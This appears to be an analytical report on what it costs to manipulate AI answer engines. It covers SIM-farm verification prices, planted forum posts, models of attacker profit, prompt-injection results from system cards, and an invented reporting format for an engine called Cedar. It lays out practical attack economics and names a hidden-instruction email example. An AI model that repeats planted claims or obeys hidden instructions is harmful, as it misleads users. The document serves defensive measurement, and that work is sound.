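Attackers who do their own posting need accounts. Most online platforms text a code to new users to confirm that a person is signing up. Sellers get around this by renting out phone numbers for a single message, from "farms" of thousands of SIM cards. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and others at Cambridge describe this trade in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025). Their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

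The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025.

| Country of the phone number | Average price | Platform | Average price worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
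| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Accounts registered with Japanese or Australian phone numbers are expensive because SIM cards cost more in those countries and buyers have to show photo identification. But high prices protect a country's public only on platforms that reveal where an account comes from. Roozenbeek points out that a Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election, and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so an attacker on those platforms has to pay the target country's price.

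Sellers spread their costs across platforms, much as the formula above spreads preparation across questions. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. According to Dek, vendors recover the cost of the card from popular platforms such as Facebook and Telegram, and earnings from the rest are profit. A low price for verifying an account on a small forum therefore doesn't show that the forum's defences are weak.

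The cost of an attack should be based on the price of a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If both vendors charged 10 cents per attempt and gave no refunds, a working account would cost 48 cents from the first and at most 11 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number used. Platforms recognise and block many virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

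Each price in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index is an average weighted by how many verifications the vendors have in stock, according to the index's *Methodology*. That is reasonable for following a market over time, but the cost of manipulation is the least an attacker would have to pay, so a tester should look for the seller with the lowest price per working account. That price could be well below the average, or above it if the cheapest phone numbers rarely work.

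Prices also change with time, demand and the law, so any price in a report needs a date. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections on Facebook or Instagram. By December 2025, an American number for WhatsApp cost about $3 on the index's dashboard, and one for X cost 8 cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Britain made SIM farms illegal in April 2025, and vendors stopped selling Russian verifications that September after Russia banned registration by third parties.

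For most sites, though, the phone number is a minor expense. A 26-cent verification costs about a quarter of the $1.08 that the Fudan group's vendor charged per post, and an account can publish many posts. What an account needs after verification, such as karma on Reddit or followers on Toutiao, is more expensive, and the Cambridge index doesn't track it.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index also quotes a 2022 price of €10 for 200 posted comments, or 5 cents each. At that price, the roughly 6,300 comments an attacker would have to post to get 250 into a training set would cost about €315. The 260,000 needed for the smallest dose tested on Graf and colleagues' largest model would cost about €13,000. Both figures are rough, because the price is for comments on social media and the estimates are for comments on ordinary web pages. They also assume that nobody deletes the comments. *Social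 Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, tests how well platforms block and remove fake accounts and activity, as well as cost. The replacement row needs removal rates of this kind.

### A price per invented topic

The vendor's price of $14 for 13 posts is about $1.08 per post. At that price, three posts on each of the Fudan group's ten invented topics would cost $32.31. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker on at least one engine, so the cost is $32.31 / 9, or about $3.60 for each topic that did.

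This calculation combines two separate experiments. The price comes from a vendor with established accounts, and the success rate comes from articles that the researchers posted themselves. Nobody has bought three posts from this vendor for $3.23 and measured the effect. The cheapest order was $14, so a buyer who needed a separate order for each topic would pay $140 for ten orders and get nine successes, at about $15.60 per success. The calculation also leaves out the researchers' work in finding the three sites they used.

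Ten topics is a small sample, even if the two experiments fit together perfectly. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate, 60–98%, corresponds to a cost between about $3.30 and $5.40. A stricter definition of success changes the cost much more. If the marker has to appear in at least half of all answers across the ten engines, only one topic passes, and the cost rises to $32.

None of these figures can be scaled up to a question that many people have already written about. On the question of whether AI will replace junior programmers, nine planted articles, worth $9.69 at the vendor's price, put a marker in about 1% of answers. Multiplying by 50 to estimate that half of the answers would cost about $485 assumes that every extra article adds as much as the first nine did, and extra articles brought diminishing returns even for invented subjects. The existing pages might also keep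 the planted ones out of the answers however much is spent. The result shows only that nine such articles weren't enough within a week.

The $3.60 also does not buy a lasting change on an engine of the attacker's choice. Markers appeared in 45 of the 100 combinations of engine and topic, so an attacker who picked an engine at random would pay about $3.23 / 0.45, or $7.20, for each topic on which a marker appeared at least once. DeepSeek cited none of the group's posts, so the test gives no finite price for that engine. The test also lasted only a week. A seller who wants the same answer for a year must pay to replace deleted posts and keep checking the engine, and must start again if the engine stops citing those sites. There are no measurements from which to estimate the cost of doing this for a year.

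### Which unit to publish

Comparing an attack's cost with what the attacker gains requires converting the cost to dollars. The dollar figure depends on every price used in the conversion, so it can change for more reasons than a count of posts, tokens or hours of labour.

| Unit | Best use | What makes it drift |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving documents | Training-data poisoning | Changes in models and training data |
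| Tokens of planted text | Comparing documents of different lengths | The same changes |
| Posts | Retrieval manipulation | Changes in moderation and in how engines choose sources |
| Computing operations | Automated search for better text | Better models and search methods |
| Expert hours | Finding a method | AI tools that do part of the work |
| Dollars | Comparing cost with gain | All of the above, plus market prices |

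The price of generating text is falling fastest, but it was already a tiny part of the total. Alber and colleagues generated 2,000 medical articles for $5, or a quarter of a cent each. The vendor's price of $1.08 per post is more than 400 times as much. If generating text became free, the price of a post might drop by a fraction of a cent. A cost stated in tokens of generated text, or in the money spent on generating them, would fall steadily while the whole attack became hardly any cheaper.

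The number of posts is steadier because it doesn't depend on who or what writes them, but it can still change. Roozenbeek notes that AI lets fake accounts adapt their messages and seem more human, which could mean fewer deletions and so fewer replacements. Fewer posts might also be enough to change an engine's answer if they are better written. However, a large volume of cheap text could lead sites to demand more proof of identity, which would make each post cost more. A good unit should reflect these changes because they would affect how hard an engine is to manipulate.

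Expert hours are harder to compare over time because testers can now hand much of their work to AI agents. Twenty hours spent searching for a method in 2026 can cover much more work than twenty hours in 2024. A report that counts hours should therefore say which tools the testers used and include the charges for AI agents in its price list.

For retrieval manipulation, the most durable record is the number of posts the attacker must make, along with the kind of site, the length of the posts, the number still online at the end and the hours of preparation. A post count alone is too vague because so much depends on the site. For training data, the equivalent is the number of documents and tokens that reach the model and the number of attempts needed to get them there. A dated price list converts these quantities into dollars. If the price of a verified account doubles next year, readers can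 recalculate the cost without repeating the experiment, but they need a new test if the engine changes.

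## Comparing the cost with what the attacker gains

Nobody is likely to pay even $14 to make an answer engine say that the Westhaven museum charges for entry, because nobody profits when visitors believe it. The same $14 would be a bargain for a router manufacturer if the engine then recommended its product to thousands of buyers. A cost deters a profit-seeking attacker only if it exceeds the expected gain, so predicting attacks requires an estimate of both.

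A tester's figure is only an upper limit on the cost of an attack. The attack is therefore profitable if the attacker gains more than that figure, but it may still be profitable if the attacker gains less.

### Cost to break, and rewards as prices

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring the security of software by its cost to break, meaning the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. He suggested that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

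The footnote matters a lot for answer engines. In the earlier invented example, preparation cost $600, each question added about $25, and 60% of attempts succeeded. If a changed answer is worth $100, an attacker with one target loses money, but an attacker with 18 targets makes a small profit because the cost per changed answer falls to about $98.

Schechter also wanted to measure the cost to break by offering money. If a company buys a working exploit for a rival's product, the rival's cost to break is at most that price, since a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same amount. If a company offers a reward for flaws in its own product, fixes every reported flaw, and eventually receives no more reports, it can argue that its cost to break is at least the reward. The security company RSA offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke the keys used in its encryption.

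A fixed reward may pay far too much for easy flaws, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait long for a higher reward, because another tester may claim it first. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) analyses this scheme as an auction and cautions that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also reflects testers' risk and the trouble of making a claim.

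The upper bound applies well to answer engines, because the Fudan group's $14 purchase is the same kind of evidence as a purchased exploit, although it shows only that one answer changed. The lower bound applies poorly. A software flaw is valuable while it is secret, and the developer can remove that value by fixing it. The developer is therefore the natural buyer, and Ozment points out that even someone who bought a flaw on the black market would be tempted to resell it to the developer.

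A planted page is public, and everyone in the trade already knows that posts on often-cited sites can change answers, so paying a reward for one example doesn't prevent the next. A vendor can also sell the same service to many clients. One with 800 clients paying $140 each would take in $112,000 a year, so it would have little reason to disclose its methods for a $10,000 reward. If nobody claimed that reward, the developer would learn very little about what the vendor's clients pay to change an answer.

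Rewards could still help if the developer offered them for new methods rather than for individual changed answers. Participants would have to work in a closed copy of the engine, as in an open contest.

### Why many feasible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most internet users escape harm each year despite careless security because an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

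Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition for a profitable attack as E{G} − C > 0. E{G} is the expected gain, averaged over all attempts, including failures. The cost C includes finding victims and turning access into money, which is often the hardest step. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice to move the money on, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Herley cites an estimate that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners only $2.7 million.

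A changed answer also has to be turned into money. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask which router to buy, and a campaign changes half of the answers. If 2% of the people who see the changed answer buy the router because of it, and each sale earns $20, the gain is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $20 = $200 a month.

A single-target attack costing $670 would pay for itself in less than four months if the answer stayed changed without further spending. If only 50 people a month asked the question, the gain would be $10 a month, and the same attack would take more than five years to recover its cost. The engine may be equally easy to manipulate in both cases, but the attack is worthwhile only in the first.

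Planted text avoids one obstacle Herley describes, which is that most criminals can't tell in advance which victims will be profitable. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable, and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the criminal must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. People who ask an answer engine for an airline's refund line have already identified themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to look for them.

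Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. By that definition, planting a page is scalable across readers, because another thousand people can see the changed answer at no extra cost. It is barely scalable across questions, since going from 1,000 questions to 2,000 in the earlier example would raise the total cost by 98%. Almost all the spending is on writing and placing text for each question.

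*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Attackers mostly ignore software with few users because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. The paper argues that language models will make these small targets worthwhile by replacing the human labour of developing exploits.

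Rarely asked questions are the equivalent for an answer engine. They tend to have little prior coverage, so they are probably cheap to manipulate. Their main protection may be that the attacker gains little. In the earlier example, an attacker with 1,000 targets spent about $43 per changed answer, and would need more than four months to recover that from a question worth $10 a month. If AI cut the spending on each question from $20 to $2, the cost per changed answer would fall to about $13, which the attacker would recover in less than six weeks.

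### How detection reduces the gain

A defender can also reduce the gain by shortening the time an attack works. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, consider a thief who uses one undisclosed flaw against victim after victim until somebody discovers it. In their model, the flaw is worth

(P_s × L − P_c × F) / P_d

to the thief, where P_s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L is the loot, P_c is the chance of conviction, F is the penalty in dollars, and P_d is the chance that a theft exposes the flaw. Doubling P_d halves the value of the flaw, even if nobody ever catches the thief.

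For the router, if each month counts as one theft, the $200 monthly gain is worth $2,000 in total when there is a 10% chance each month that the method stops working, and $1,000 when the chance is 20%. In the 10% case, a legal risk of 0.1% a month of losing $50,000 would reduce the monthly gain by an average of $50, lowering the total from $2,000 to $1,500.

The formula is suitable only if exposure ends the whole attack. A software company can fix a flaw for everyone, but when a moderator deletes a planted post, the method still works and the attacker pays for another post. Changing how the engine selects its sources is closer to a software fix. Deletions should therefore be counted in the attacker's running costs, and P_d should cover only changes that disable the method.

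### When two sellers can both manipulate the answer

A seller also has to consider what rivals will do. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two sellers of interchangeable products who decide in every period whether to manipulate an engine's recommendations. The market is worth 1 per period.

The success probability p is the chance that an attack works. The attack cost c is a fraction of the market's value in one period. The discount factor δ measures patience, so income one period later counts for δ times as much as income today. The fraction of the market that survives when both attacks succeed and the recommendations become unreliable is β. Hu bases this damage on Nestaas and colleagues' tests of competing sellers.

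A seller's income in one period depends on both decisions:

- If neither attacks, each gets 1/2.
- If only one attacks, the attacker gets 1/2 + p/2 − c and the other gets (1 − p)/2.
- If both attack, each gets 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c.

In the range Hu studies, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller does better by attacking in any single period, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack. What can restrain them is the threat of retaliation. Hu first assumes that after one attack the other seller attacks in every later period. Restraint then pays if

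δ ≥ δ* = (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²).

A lower success rate doesn't always make attacking less attractive. For δ = 0.6, β = 0.2 and c = 0.02, the table compares the total discounted income of a seller who never attacks with that of one who attacks first and then faces permanent retaliation.

| Success rate p | Income with restraint | Income from attacking | δ* | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
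| 90% | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.56 | No |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.30 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.24 | 0.56 | No |

At a 90% success rate, the first attack earns an extra 0.43, but retaliation then costs the attacker 0.34 in every later period. The discounted value of that loss is 0.52, so the attacker does better by not attacking. When a defence cuts the success rate to 40%, the extra income falls to 0.18 and the discounted loss to 0.13, so attacking becomes profitable. The loss shrinks faster than the income because attacks harm the market only when both succeed, and the probability of that is p², where p is the success rate.

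These numbers meet Hu's conditions. The prisoner's dilemma requires c to be less than p/2 − (1 − β)p²/2, which is 0.126, 0.136 and 0.046 at the three success rates, all above 0.02. Attacking is the better choice when the success rate is between about 12% and 72%, and the incentive is greatest at p = (1 − δ)/(2δ(1 − β)), or about 42%. A defence that cut the success rate from 90% to 80% would leave restraint the better choice, but one that cut it to between about 12% and 72% would give attackers a reason to attack.

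However, the paradox depends on assumptions that often won't hold, including that sellers can't choose a weaker attack. If they can, a seller facing a 90% success rate could choose a method that works 42% of the time, so attacking would already have been profitable before the defence existed. In Hu's analysis of this case, a cap on the success rate anywhere above 42% doesn't change the best available payoff, so the defence is useless but not harmful.

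Permanent retaliation is also a strong assumption. Hu considers a milder strategy, tit for tat, in which a seller answers one attack with one attack. Under this strategy, the condition for restraint becomes δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p, and a lower success rate always makes restraint easier. Retaliation also requires sellers to see each other's attacks. Real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, which Hu acknowledges would make restraint harder to maintain.

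A higher cost helps under either strategy. In the numerical example, raising c from 0.02 to 0.042 removes the incentive to attack first at every success rate. Whether the cost recurs also matters. At a 10% success rate, a seller attacks if it pays 0.02 only once, but not if it pays 0.02 every period. This favours defences that keep costing the attacker money, such as finding and deleting posts, over a single check when someone opens an account.

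Hu's estimates of c range from 0.00015 to 0.45, which makes the model's predictions uncertain. Hu divided the computing bills from experiments by Pfrommer and colleagues, which were about $15, $50 and $450 depending on the provider, by a market worth between $1,000 and $100,000 per period. Those bills were for research rather than a campaign on the web, so the true value may fall outside even this range.

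### Control of a decision is not the attacker's profit

The most detailed comparison of cost and gain concerns AI agents that trade shares. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, added invented news to such an agent's information and recorded whether its decision to buy, sell or hold changed. Most tests used GPT-4o-mini and 15 American stocks. Two short news items changed the decision on every stock in every run. One reported a chief executive's arrest, and the other reported a finance chief's resignation after an admission of inflated revenue.

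The agent had $20,000 to spend, half of it borrowed. This table adapts the study's accounting for N agents that read the same post.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the text | Under $0.01 | Price of a language model |
| Trades induced | N × $16,000 | Simulated trading on past prices |
| Attacker's profit from trading ahead of the agents | N × $10 | Rough estimate |

Wang and Saxena point out that the attacker doesn't receive the $16,000, which is the value of the shares that the agent trades. The attacker's gain is the $10, and they note that collecting even that takes capital and a brokerage account, which the attacker in this study doesn't have. Dividing $16,000 by one cent, which gives a return of more than a million to one, therefore overstates what the attacker gains.

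The penny also understates the cost, because the researchers put the invented item directly into the agent's news feed. If getting a post into the feeds cost $14, the attacker would need two agents to make a profit, and at $670 they would need 68. The study doesn't estimate how many agents read the same feed, so it doesn't show whether the attack would be profitable.

### Sellers and fraudsters

Sellers of real products are the easiest attackers to analyse, because they can estimate the value of a recommendation from their sales. In the Fudan group's survey, they already pay up to $2,500 a month for visibility in AI answers, which is some evidence of the gain they expect. But they have a reputation to protect and assets that a court can seize, so legal risk deters them more than it deters an anonymous account holder.

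Fraudsters may need to change far fewer answers. Suppose a fraudster wants an engine to give out a false customer-support number for an airline. If 500 people a month ask for the number and only 10% get the false one, 50 people see it. If half of them call and one caller in five loses $300, the fraudster takes in $1,500 a month. A report that gave only the cost of changing half of the answers would greatly overstate the cost of this fraud. For questions about phone numbers, payment details and web addresses, testers should also report the cost of changing 5% or 10% of the answers.

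The fraudster still has to answer 25 calls a month and persuade the callers to pay. Herley classes such labour-intensive scams as non-scalable, because twice as many victims take about twice as much work. This work limits how much one fraudster can earn, but it doesn't protect the people who call.

### A state that will pay anything

Even a government has a finite budget, so the cost of manipulating answers determines how many it can change and for how long. But the cost may not predict whether a government will attack, because one that wants to spread propaganda doesn't need a profit. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues leave states out of their economic argument for a similar reason.

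If it costs s to change an answer and u a week to keep it changed, a budget B can maintain

B / (s + uT)

answers for T weeks. With $1 million, s = $100 and u = $50, a state could maintain about 1,670 false answers for ten weeks. If both costs rose tenfold, it could maintain about 167 for the same period. It could also change 1,000 answers at $1,000 each, but then it would have nothing left to maintain them.

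Money can't remove every constraint on an attacker. A larger campaign is easier to notice, and Herley observes that attacks reaching millions of people alert defenders. New posts also take time to enter an index, so a state that decides to act three days before an election may be too late to affect the answers on some engines.

The best-known state-aligned example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites republishing pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites.

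Differences in the questions asked probably explain much of the gap between the results. NewsGuard asked about 15 false claims that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated someone trying to produce propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network appeared mostly where reliable sources had published little, which fits the live tests on invented topics. Neither result gives a cost of manipulation, because neither connects the network's spending to a change in the answers. A false claim may also have reached a chatbot through a source outside the network.

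The objection is right about a few very valuable answers. If a state wants to manipulate only the answer about where people in one city should vote, raising the cost from $100 to $10,000 won't stop it. For these questions, the developer should take the answer directly from the election authority, so that planted posts can't affect it. Herley accepts that defending against every attack makes sense where the stakes are high enough, and objects only to demanding it for everyone.

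### Why harm needs its own estimate

An attacker can cause public losses without profiting from them. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes.

An attack can also succeed without leaving its victim poorer. When Wang and Saxena fed their trading agent false good news for two months, its account ended an average of $1,309 higher than without the attack, because most of the shares the attack led it to buy happened to rise. With false bad news, the account ended an average of $309 lower. The posts cost about the same in both cases, so the victim's loss could not be estimated from the cost of the attack.

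Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, similarly distinguish the strength of software, measured by the expected cost of finding a flaw, from the risk of running it, which also depends on the number of potential adversaries. A very weak answer about hot-dog champions can carry almost no risk, less than a much stronger answer about drug doses.

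A single score that divided harm by cost would hide differences in who might attack. An answer that costs $100 to change and would do $10,000 of damage would get the same score as one that costs $10,000 to change and would do $1 million of damage. But a petty fraudster might attack the first, while only a well-funded opponent might attack the second.

Developers need to know both what the attacker gains and how much harm the attack does, because the two figures inform different decisions. Suppose an attack costs $50, earns the attacker $200 and does $20,000 of damage to the public. To deter an attacker who wants a profit, the developer has to raise the cost of the attack above $200. Doing so would be worth spending up to $20,000. A developer who looked only at the attacker's $200 might decide the problem was too small to fix.

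## How developers could report manipulation costs

Developers of leading AI models already test their models against planted web content and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. But these tests mostly check whether a hidden instruction can take control of the model, and developers report the results as success rates. To publish a cost of manipulation, a developer would need new tests and a new reporting format.

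### What developers publish now

The tests of planted text in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concern prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that an AI agent will read. Anthropic's example is an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys. A planted claim needs no instruction, so an engine that ignored every hidden instruction could still repeat a forum post's claim about the Westhaven museum's $12 charge.

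The security company Gray Swan ran the main outside test in that card, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Most of the successes came when the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic ran its own test for web browsing and chose only environments where the model always encounters the attack. That sets the chance of exposure to 1, as many laboratory tests of planted claims do.

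OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of attacks that the model resists, rather than the share that succeed. On OpenAI's own tests of instructions planted in outside content, this rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The earlier figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which cautions that such rates don't give the probability of a breach in ordinary use. Gray Swan's attacks were harder to resist, succeeding within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI has also retired an older prompt-injection test called "Search and Function-Calling" because recent models get near-perfect scores on it, but those scores don't show that a model would reject a false claim in a search result.

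Both companies report how success grows with the number of attempts, which is a first step toward a cost curve. For jailbreaks, OpenAI plots success against an "attacker budget" of n attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all n. According to VentureBeat, planting instructions on a screen worked against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. An attempt in a laboratory takes almost no time or money, but an attacker on the web may need another account and another week for each one. Neither company's section on prompt injection converts attempts into money, accounts or hours of work.

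*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of its own testing, also concerns instructions that make a model mishandle a user's data or permissions. Google published it with *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), in which Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date.

Gray Swan's benchmark, which draws its attacks from public competitions, is the closest thing to a shared independent scheme. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these competitions and has co-authors from the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Rival developers have therefore agreed to let one outside company attack their models in the same way. They could extend the arrangement to false claims.

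### Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google has also acted against the people who plant text, by extending its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. He uses the Cornell Tech tests of planted forum comments to explain why the rule is difficult to enforce at the source.

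The rule affects some attackers much more than others. A company that fills its own website with misleading comparisons could lose its place in Google's results, which may be worth far more than the manipulated answer. Someone who adds 13 words to a popular Reddit thread risks only an account. Google could demote the thread, but that would also make the honest comments that made it useful harder to find.

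Google could measure the cost of manipulation before and after a change in enforcement, using the same questions and methods. This would show how much harder manipulation has become, which the existence of a rule doesn't show. Google is unusually well placed to do this because it runs both the search index and the answer engine.

### A reporting format

The form below would fit on a page. Cedar is an invented engine, and every entry and figure for it is invented.

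| Field | Entry for Cedar (invented) |
|---|---|
| Engine and date | Cedar 3.2 with web search and default settings, October 5 to November 13, 2026; a fallback model wrote 4% of the answers |
| Question panel | 30 questions: 10 with no prior coverage, 10 with 1–20 independent pages and 10 with more than 20; half of each group secret |
| Answers before the test | The false claim appeared in less than 1% of answers |
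| Success event | The answer states the false claim as true, in the judgment of two readers |
| Success threshold (τ) | Half of all answers over 28 days, reached in at least 8 of 10 repeated campaigns |
| Adversary class | One person with no existing accounts or websites and no inside knowledge, who can keep up to 40 posts online |
| Methods tried | New posts on public sites, comments on existing pages, a new website, automated rewriting |
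| Methods not tried | Buying established accounts, paying a news site |
| Testing budget | 500 hours of expert work and $40,000 in computing charges; the last cheaper method appeared at hour 310 |
| Test setting | A closed copy of the engine and the web, with deletion rates from harmless live posts |
| Duration | 28 days with deleted posts replaced; without replacement, the typical change lasted 11 days |

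The table gives separate results for each level of prior coverage. Costs are counted in posts that the attacker has to keep online. The last column gives the number of pages or posts an honest organisation needed to get a true correction adopted.

| Prior coverage (all figures invented) | Median cost | Interval for the median | Cheapest question | Dollars, one target | Dollars per question, 100 targets | True correction |
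|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 posts | 1 to 5 | 1 post | $378 | $36 | 1 |
| Some | 10 posts | 5 to 20 | 2 posts | $490 | $148 | 2 |
| Heavy | More than 40 posts | 20 to more than 40 | 10 posts | More than $910 | More than $568 | 5 |

The dollar columns use a price list that Cedar's developer would publish beside them. Finding suitable sites takes ten hours at $30 an hour, a $50 set of accounts lasts for ten targets, and each post takes 20 minutes, or $10. Sites delete 10% of the posts each week, so keeping ten posts online for four weeks takes 14 posts. A single target therefore costs $300 + $50 + $140 = $490. An attacker with 100 targets searches for sites only once and buys ten sets of accounts, so each target costs $3 + $5 + $140 = $148.

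The intervals don't assume any particular shape for the distribution of costs. If the ten questions are a random sample of their kind, the range from the second-lowest cost to the second-highest will contain the true median about 98% of the time. The intervals account only for the choice of questions, so a cleverer attacker could still lower every number in the table.

Mistakes in fields that look like formalities, such as the engine's version, have already affected published results. When a request to Fable 5.1 triggers a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, that older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time against those responses and never against the 369 that came from Fable 5.1. A reader who saw only the overall rate of 9.26% under the name Fable 5.1 would draw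 the wrong conclusion about both models.

Reported settings can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, because a default had changed. For an answer engine, the reported version should cover the search system as well as the model. Mochizuki and colleagues found that when an engine's political answers cited few official sources, its search results also tended to contain few of them and more pages that outsiders could easily publish. They attribute the exposure to manipulation more to the search step than to the model's choice among the results. A developer could therefore change the cost of manipulation by changing only the search system.

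The choice of success event affects comparisons between engines because some cite far more sources than others. In the baseline survey by Liu and colleagues, Grok averaged 52.2 citations per question and Qwen averaged 6.5. An engine that lists 50 links has many more chances to cite a planted page, even if the page has no effect on the answer.

Developers could also build better panels than outsiders can, because they have their engines' private query logs. Without those logs, Liu and colleagues divided their questions equally among product recommendations, technical documentation, news and personal experience, and they don't claim that this mix matches real use. A developer could draw questions at random from each category in its logs and report each category's share of real traffic, without publishing anyone's queries.

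The list of untried methods is probably the entry a developer would most like to leave out. In Cedar's case, the testers didn't buy established accounts, and a vendor with a stock of them might do the same job for much less than $378. A reader can see from the form that the figure doesn't account for such a vendor.

### Combining the questions

Cedar's developer will want one number for the front page. The mean would be a poor choice, though it is the obvious one. This table shows invented manipulation costs for all 30 questions, with an invented estimate of each group's share of the panel's total potential harm.

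| Posts needed (all figures invented) | Questions | Share of potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 2% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 4 | 34% |
| 20 | 3 | 8% |
| 40 | 3 | 17% |
| More than 40 | 6 | 35% |

Counting the six unfinished questions as 40 posts each gives a mean of about 17 posts. If each actually takes 400 posts, the mean is about 89. The engine then looks five times as hard to manipulate, even though an attacker can still manipulate nine of the questions with one or two posts.

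The same problem occurs in real results. In Anthropic's browser test, Fable 5.1 without its special safeguards followed planted instructions in 2.64% of attempts. The test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. All 29 successful attacks came from ten scenarios, where attacks succeeded 29% of the time. Anthropic publishes the number of scenarios beside the overall rate, so readers can see that the successes were concentrated.

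Cedar's median is 10 posts, no matter how many posts the six unfinished questions would have taken. The median describes a typical question on the panel, so it helps readers judge how far to trust the engine in general. But it depends on the mix of questions. If the panel had 20 heavily covered questions instead of 10, with the same spread of costs, the median would double to 20 posts even though the engine hadn't changed. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing a median for each level of coverage.

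A low percentile is closer to what an attacker cares about, because an attacker who only wants to embarrass a company will target whichever question is cheapest to manipulate. The 10th percentile is the cost below which the cheapest tenth of questions fall, and for Cedar it is one post. The cheapest question on a small panel is a poor estimate of the cheapest answer on the engine. A panel of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one question from the cheapest tenth of all similar questions, but only a 26% chance of including one from the cheapest hundredth. Testers would need 299 questions to raise that second chance to 95%.

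Neither figure measures the harm a false answer would do. An attacker can change 14 of Cedar's answers with five posts or fewer, but these are mostly about snack bars and keyboards and account for 6% of the potential harm. With ten posts, the attacker can change four more answers, and the share of potential harm rises to 40% because one of the four concerns the dose of a common drug. A developer with money to fix only one answer should fix the one about the drug dose, even though 14 others take fewer posts to change.

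The harm-weighted figure to publish is therefore "ten posts put 40% of the potential harm within reach", which keeps the harm and the cost separate. But somebody has to estimate the harm. A developer that set the weights itself could make the figure look better by giving drug doses less weight, so someone else should set the weights before the test starts.

### Making two developers comparable

Suppose Cedar reports a median of 10 posts and a rival reports 30. The rival may be three times as hard to manipulate, or its testers may have been worse. Results in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 show how much the tester matters. Gray Swan ran two automated attackers against the same four models in the same 40 coding scenarios. The second attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success,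 for models with thinking on and without the safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Model | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
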